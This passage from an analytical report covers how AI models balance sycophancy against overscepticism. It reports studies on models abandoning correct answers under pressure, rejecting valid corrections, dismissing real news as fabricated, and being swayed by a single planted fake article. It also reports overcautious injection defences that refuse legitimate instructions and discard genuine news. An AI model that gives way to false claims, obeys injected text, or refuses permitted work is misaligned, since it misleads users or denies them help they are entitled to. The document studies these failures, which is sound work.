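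The briefing raised the average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered the average for false ones from 3.25 to 2.63. The chance that the model would rate a random true claim above a random false one rose from 68% to 81%. A simple prompt to think about accuracy didn't help.

The reminder mattered more for a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the briefing covered only the strategies, the model's average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 but its rating of false ones didn't fall, so it had become more sceptical and less discerning. With the reminder added, its rating of true claims rose and its rating of false ones fell.

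GPT-4o wrote all of the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources. The briefing may therefore have worked partly by helping the models recognise a style of writing. If so, a plainly written lie would be harder to catch. Guo and colleagues also tested the briefings on 749 people. Their belief in true claims hardly changed, but the full briefing didn't significantly improve their average discernment.

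### When giving way corrects a mistake

Users are sometimes right when they object. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged the answers that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to maths and medical questions. The model replaced a wrong answer with a correct one in 43.5% of cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 14.7%. The researchers call these progressive and regressive sycophancy. Simple objections produced the most corrections, and objections that cited a source produced the most new errors.

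When the models gave way, they therefore changed from a wrong answer to a right one about three times as often as the reverse, but this doesn't show that they could tell good objections from bad ones. Both figures are shares of all cases, so they depend on how many answers were wrong at first. If three quarters had been wrong, the models would have given way about 58% of the time whether they were right or wrong, which would show no discernment. If half had been wrong, they would have corrected 87% of their wrong answers and abandoned 29% of their correct ones.

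Yang and colleagues, who used the same benchmark to compare training stages, measured only harmful changes of answer because a change from a wrong answer to a correct one is "not clearly an error". That suits a study of where sycophancy comes from, but a developer who tries only to lower the rate of harmful changes could reach zero with a model that never changes its answer.

An objection that contains no new information can lead a model to fix a mistake if the model has enough space to reason. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, had Qwen3-4B answer multiple-choice questions and then asked, "Are you sure?" With replies limited to 96 tokens, the model abandoned 8.4% of its correct answers and fixed 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and fixed 43.2%.

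Whether this helps overall depends on how often the model was right at first. If it fixes a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its correct ones, an objection raises accuracy only when

initial accuracy < c / (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B, the initial accuracy above which objections do harm was 59% with short replies and 76% with long ones. The model started at about 66%, so objections lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points with short replies, a change within the margin of error, and raised it by 5.7 points with long ones. A model that started at 90% with the same long-reply rates would lose about 8 points. A model that is right more often has more correct answers to lose when it gives way to objections that contain no information.

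The first answers involved no reasoning, so some of the gain probably came from the chance to reason rather than from the objection. The longer replies also didn't prevent unjustified changes. Qwen3-4B still dropped 11.3% of the correct answers it had rated at least 90% likely.

Lee also altered the model's internal states to make it keep its answers. In a version of the test without reasoning, this cut the share of correct answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the share of wrong answers it fixed from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy didn't change. Applying the change only when the first answer was correct, and the opposite change otherwise, would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points. When Lee used the model's internal states to guess which answers were correct, accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points.

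### Rejecting valid corrections

Training a model to resist false claims can make it reject true ones. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 questions that models had answered incorrectly, then had a user tentatively suggest the correct answer. Three models with about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on examples that discourage sycophancy, accepted only 27–47% of these corrections.

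SMART is a proposed method that trains a model on reasoning paths found by a search program. It rewards the model for reaching the correct answer and for each step that reduces its uncertainty about that answer. The table compares SMART with other methods on Qwen2.5 7B. The middle column gives accuracy when the user's question contains a mistake. The original model's accuracy was 56.7% when the question contained no mistake.

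| Method | Accuracy despite the user's mistake | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

The step-by-step prompt left the model ready to accept almost anything, and fine-tuning made it reject more of both kinds of claim. SMART did better on both measures, which a change of threshold alone can't explain. But a model that has learned to work out the answer can do well here without considering what the user says, and that wouldn't help with facts only the user knows. SMART's advantage in accepting corrections was also smaller in Mistral 7B and disappeared in Llama 2 7B, which accepted slightly more with just the step-by-step prompt.

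Training against sycophancy can also teach a model to distrust information because it comes from the user. Ma and colleagues gave models the same supporting evidence either as a reference note or as something the user thought. Before any extra training, all four models accepted the evidence less often when it came from the user. Training Llama 3.1 8B only to resist pressure widened this gap on maths problems. After that training, the share of wrong answers it corrected fell by 18 percentage points when a worked solution came as a note and by 53 when the solution came from the user. The solution was equally sound in both cases, and the model could have checked it.

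*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested whether seven widely used assistants would accept correct suggestions and resist wrong ones. It found that models more willing to change their answers weren't necessarily better at choosing when to do so.

### Disbelieving real news

Models can also be too sceptical about events after their training data ended. Just before Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince the model of the date. Storyboard18 reports that Gemini insisted it was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles and screenshots of Google searches, it called them fabricated and pointed to supposed signs of AI manipulation. *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, in The Hans India, quotes Karpathy as saying that the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it".

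Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the search tool. Once it was on, Gemini checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologised. A model without a clock or a search tool can't confirm the date, but developers always release models after the training data ends. Gemini should have treated a date a year after its training data ended as quite likely, even before Karpathy showed it any evidence. The mistake seems to have come from a poor starting assumption as well as a high threshold.

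Scepticism can also make a model slower. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes Gemini treating real news from 2026 as fiction, a request for predictions or a test. Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but used a lot of time and tokens.

A larger experiment shows that the same models can be too trusting in one task and too sceptical in another. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, studied systems that read the news before forecasting events such as changes in share prices. They placed one fake article among five passages. The fake article reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had contradicted it. Only about 6% of the models' written explanations expressed doubt that the reported event had happened.

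The researchers then showed four models the passages one at a time and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fakes but also 46% of the genuine passages. Claude Sonnet 5 was the strictest, flagging all the fakes and 68% of the genuine passages. GLM-5.3 Flash flagged 92% of the fakes and 20% of the genuine passages.

The combined results suggest that the models can tell genuine passages from fakes, although Zhang and Stadie say they can't, because they have no way to check recent events. The results give a d′ of about 2.1, higher than GPT-6 Luna's in the earlier test, with a very strict threshold. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, the models would accept about 86% of genuine passages and 14% of fakes. When told that exactly one of the five passages was fake, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. The way the fakes were written may have helped, since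 each addressed the forecasting question directly.

A strict threshold is especially wasteful when fakes are rare. If one passage in 1,000 were fake, a filter with these error rates would probably remove it, along with about 457 genuine ones.

A fake article reversed 74% of forecasts, but only 23% when a filter first removed the flagged passages, which is about the rate expected without a fake article. But the filter also removed 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of genuine articles containing fresh news. With no fake article present, the filter changed 27% of decisions, while rerunning the unfiltered system changed 18%. Only 37% of confident forecasts stayed confident and kept the same direction.

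When there was no attack, the filter didn't measurably reduce forecast accuracy, though the test couldn't detect a difference of a few points. Much of the news the filter removed may have made little difference to predictions this uncertain, but a user who asked for a news summary would have noticed immediately that it was missing.

### Instructions the user wants followed

An agent that ignored every instruction in a document would be safe from injections, but it couldn't follow a setup guide, the formatting rules in a journal's template or a manager's emailed list of changes to a report.

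The formula for weighing errors by their harm applies to instructions too. If obeying a malicious instruction does 99 times as much harm as ignoring a legitimate one, the agent should be more than 99% sure that the user would want an instruction followed before obeying it. But the potential harm varies from step to step. Creating an empty folder does little harm even if an attacker asked for it, whereas sending someone a password could do a lot. An agent can therefore follow most of a setup guide on modest evidence and ask the user to confirm the few dangerous steps.

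A model that recognises attacks by their wording may also refuse to translate a phishing email for a security trainer, or to give a novelist feedback on a scene where one character tells another to ignore their orders. Attack success rates don't reveal these mistakes, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A test that measures them needs to include harmless requests worded like attacks, and documents with instructions that the model should follow.

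The measured loss of usefulness from injection defences varies widely. ASIDE left usefulness almost unchanged in most of the models tested on single questions. Shilov and colleagues' attention gates had little effect on Llama 3.3 70B's performance on most agent benchmarks, but nearly halved its completion rate on one. SecAlign resisted fewer attacks than the gates and still made the same model worse at some tasks, so a stronger defence doesn't always reduce usefulness more than a weaker one.

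### Fast, smart and secure

In the essay republished on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan argue that people want AI agents to be fast, smart and secure, but can probably have only two of the three. Their example is a drive-through restaurant where a customer orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. A restaurant needs speed and security, so they recommend training the agent narrowly on food orders and having it pass anything else to a manager.

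Schneier and Raghavan base this on how people avoid being tricked. A restaurant worker knows what is normal for the job, learns from repeated dealings with others, and has procedures to follow. If something seems wrong, the worker can stop and ask the boss. They say language models lack this reflex to pause, and that developers have designed them to give an answer instead of admitting ignorance. An agent that handles many kinds of request without stopping will therefore sometimes make a serious mistake.

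Some experiments support the idea that caution takes time. Qwen3-4B fixed far more of its mistakes when it wrote longer replies. Zhang and Stadie also combined their news filter with a second defence, which splits the news between separate runs of the model so that one fake article can't reach them all. Together, they stopped attacks with up to four articles, but needed 48 model calls per forecast instead of one. They also discarded 39% of the genuine news. Even then, 16 slightly altered copies of real articles got through often enough to change forecasts.

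But the trilemma is a conjecture, and Schneier and Raghavan don't say how fast, smart or secure an agent must be to count as a counterexample. It plausibly describes the choices available with a given model, but it is weaker as a claim about future progress, because a new model can improve in several ways at once. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much harder to hijack in PromptArmor's test, though some attacks still succeeded. Schneier and Raghavan themselves attribute models' overconfidence and eagerness to please to training choices, which developers could change.

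The opposing view is that a model can hold firm answers, weigh its sources and accept good corrections at the same time. Ma and colleagues argue that developers should aim for selectivity instead of just suppressing sycophancy. They tried to separate the internal directions associated with yielding to pressure from those associated with accepting evidence, then adjusted the models along them. With the separated directions, ten of 36 settings made a model better at accepting evidence without making it yield more, up from five. The gains were small, but they suggest that the two behaviours can be at least partly separated.

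Several models already show parts of this combination:

- **Firm answers:** In *PARROT* (2025), GPT-5 followed false claims attributed to an authority 4% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so at most 11% of the time. Firmness protects a model's wrong answers too, so these rates alone don't show good judgement.
- **Weighing sources:** The larger Qwen2.5 assistants that Yao and colleagues tested clearly discounted a source described as almost always wrong.
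- **Accepting good corrections:** Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' balanced training made Llama 3.1 70B better at accepting corrections as well as at keeping correct answers.

These results come from different tests, so they don't show that any one model has all three abilities. In Shapira and colleagues' test, for example, Claude Opus 5 resisted most claims from users, but also most claims from trustworthy sources.
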